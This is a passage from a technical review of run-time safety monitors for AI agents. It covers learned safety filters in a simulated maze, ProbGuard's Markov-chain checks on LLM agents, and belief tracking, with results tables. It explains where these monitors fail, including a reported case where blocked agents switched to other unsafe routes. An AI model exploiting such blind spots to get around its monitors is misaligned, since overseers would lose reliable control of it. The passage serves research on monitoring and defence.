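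The test task is a simulated maze in which a ball must reach a goal without touching the walls or a randomly placed block. The team compared three ways of using the safety labels. The first trains only a classifier on top of an existing world model. The second uses the labels when training the world model, and the third trains a separate encoder on the labels alone. The team used conformal calibration to set each filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

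| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted, if the block causes the danger | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision, compared with 7% when using the separate encoder.

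The first filter stayed within its limit of accepting about 2% of all unsafe actions, but it accepted 15% of those that were unsafe because of the block. The overall rate stayed low because most unsafe actions involve the walls. To confirm the cause, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The first filter gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, while the filter with the separate encoder was right about both scenes in 86% of pairs.

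The results come from one simulated maze and one world model. In the comparison of goals reached, the separate encoder used the classifier from its own training while the other two used a standard one, which makes the comparison slightly uneven.

### Hand-made states for a language-model agent

An agent built on a language model chooses its actions by generating text, and its full state includes everything it has read and done so far. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) reduces this to a few true-or-false statements that an expert selects. For a household robot, these might be "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for at least ten minutes". Each possible combination of true and false values is one *symbolic state*, and the expert marks the unsafe ones.

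ProbGuard then works as follows:

- It records runs of the agent and converts each into a sequence of symbolic states.
- It counts the transitions to obtain a Markov chain. In the stove example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to "stove on", which gives a probability of 0.17. Laplace smoothing gives unseen transitions a small probability, unless the expert has ruled them out.
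- A model checker calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from each symbolic state.
- While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up this probability for the current state. If it is below a threshold $\theta$, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

Wang and Wei tested the method on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, an older model, using 30 recorded runs per task.

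| Response to an alert | $\theta$ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent at 0.9 was safer and more useful than stopping it at 0.5. The strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but the agent then completed only about one task in ten.

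ProbGuard was also tested on Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms in safe test drives and gave a warning before every violation. The average warning time was less than a second in three of the seven scenarios and at most 15.8 seconds in the others. At 0.7, the longest average rose to 38.7 seconds, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe drive, so its alarms did not distinguish safe drives from unsafe ones.

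In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for LLM agents. They consider run-time monitoring the most mature approach to enforcement, but found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. In one study they describe, a safety check stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than one task in 20 ended with the right result and no violation, because the agents switched to other unsafe routes. They rate this kind of evidence as low because most of the main claims rest on one or two studies. If the finding holds up, it is a problem for any chain learned from unmonitored runs, because a blocked agent may take routes that rarely appear in the recordings.

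### What the symbols leave out

As the stove example shows, a reasonable choice of statements can easily break the Markov assumption by leaving out something from the past that still affects what happens next.

Suppose the agent leaves the kitchen with the stove on. Nine of ten such absences last five minutes, and the tenth lasts twelve, which exceeds the limit of ten. Until the limit is reached, the symbolic state is always "stove on, agent away, less than ten minutes". One in ten visits to this state ends in a violation, so without smoothing the chain gives a 0.9 probability that the absence will end safely, both in the first minute and in the ninth. But an agent that is still away after six minutes is certain to exceed the limit. A monitor that raises an alert when this probability falls below 0.9 would not do so before the violation.

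For traffic laws with a deadline, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state. A car that must stop within ten seconds of a yellow light, for example, gets a separate state for each tenth of a second that remains. But ProbGuard still builds its chain of the car's behaviour from the original symbolic states, which don't include the countdown. If two cars are in the same original symbolic state, and one has gone nine seconds without stopping while the other has just reached the light, both therefore have the same estimated chance of stopping in the next tenth of a second.

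An engineer could test the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state by grouping recorded visits to a state by how long they had lasted or which state came before, then comparing what followed. Thirty runs are rarely enough for this test, and they are too few for the statistical guarantee that Wang and Wei discuss, an error of at most 0.1 in the safety probability with 95% confidence. That guarantee would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. For driving, it would take 185 to 1,016, but only if transitions that never occurred in the data are impossible. Smoothing would remove the need to assume they are impossible, but would make the required number of runs impractically large.

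Wang and Wei acknowledge that their guarantee covers only sampling error, so collecting enough runs would not correct a poor choice of states. In the driving tests, the symbolic states come from Apollo's own perception, so if Apollo fails to detect a pedestrian, ProbGuard looks up the probability for an empty road.

The expert can also define the unsafe set incorrectly, and having a language model define it instead is risky. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations from plain language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning.

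### When the model is wrong

An agent can also track a belief over hidden states instead of treating its symbolic state as known. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, September 2026) adds a separate program that updates the belief by Bayes' rule and passes only the result to the language model. On the Tiger problem, an agent based on GPT-4o opened the right door in 38 of 40 runs with this program. When the agent received only the latest observation, it opened the right door in 32 of 40 runs, because it chose a door after the first sound instead of listening again. On a larger computer-security task, the differences in reward were too small to distinguish from chance.

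The program requires a POMDP. Chattopadhayay and Halder state that none of their guarantees hold if this model is misspecified, and that with a learned model the guarantees are only as good as the model's match to the real environment. Every reach probability depends on its model in the same way.

Their program has one built-in warning sign. If an observation has zero probability under the model, the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero. The program then records the event for a person to review and continues with a fixed substitute belief. They describe this check as a diagnostic rather than a safeguard.

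A zero denominator is a useful diagnostic, but smoothing gives every reading a positive probability, so the denominator is never zero. An engineer then has to look for runs of very unlikely readings instead. Neither check would reveal a missing variable that leaves the readings looking normal. For example, a full bottle of rice looks exactly like an empty one, and neither produces a reading that is unlikely under the model.

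### More states, fewer data for each

Adding a missing yes/no variable to the analysis can double the number of states. In the security task of Chattopadhayay and Halder, six computers that are each either vulnerable or protected give 64 states. Twenty computers would give about a million states, and a full belief update would take about $10^{12}$ steps, because the number of steps grows with the square of the number of states.

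This hardly affects ProbGuard, because it calculates the probabilities in advance. Its checks took 13 milliseconds with eight states and less than 50 with 32, which is negligible next to the time a language model needs. The difficulty is getting enough data to estimate the transition probabilities. A chain with eight states has up to 64 of them and one with 32 has up to 1,024, and Wang and Wei estimate them all from 30 runs.

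The maze data show both sides of the trade-off. Mootz and colleagues divided 96,000 transitions into cells, using nine action groups and a varying number of latent-state groups. The table gives the overlap for the separate encoder. The last column gives the highest rate of unsafe transitions, at 95% confidence, that an average-sized cell could have if none were observed in it.

| Groups of latent states | Overlap | Average transitions per cell | Unsafe rate that a zero count allows |
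|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.52–0.54 | 213 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.44–0.46 | 107 | 0.028 |
| 200 | 0.37 | 53 | 0.055 |

With more groups, the filter has to refuse fewer safe actions, but there is less evidence that each apparently safe cell is safe. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero and the data would be almost no help in predicting the next transition. With 100 groups, a filter that refused every cell with a recorded unsafe transition still accepted 1.1% to 1.3% of the unsafe actions in new data.

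Choosing better variables reduces overlap more than adding groups does. The planner's latent state has 192 numbers, and its overlap is still 0.84 to 0.86 with 200 groups. The separate encoder uses 20 numbers and has less overlap with 50 groups, because training on safety labels made it retain information about the block. Those labels recorded contact with the walls and the block, so the training did not push the encoder to retain information about unlabelled dangers.
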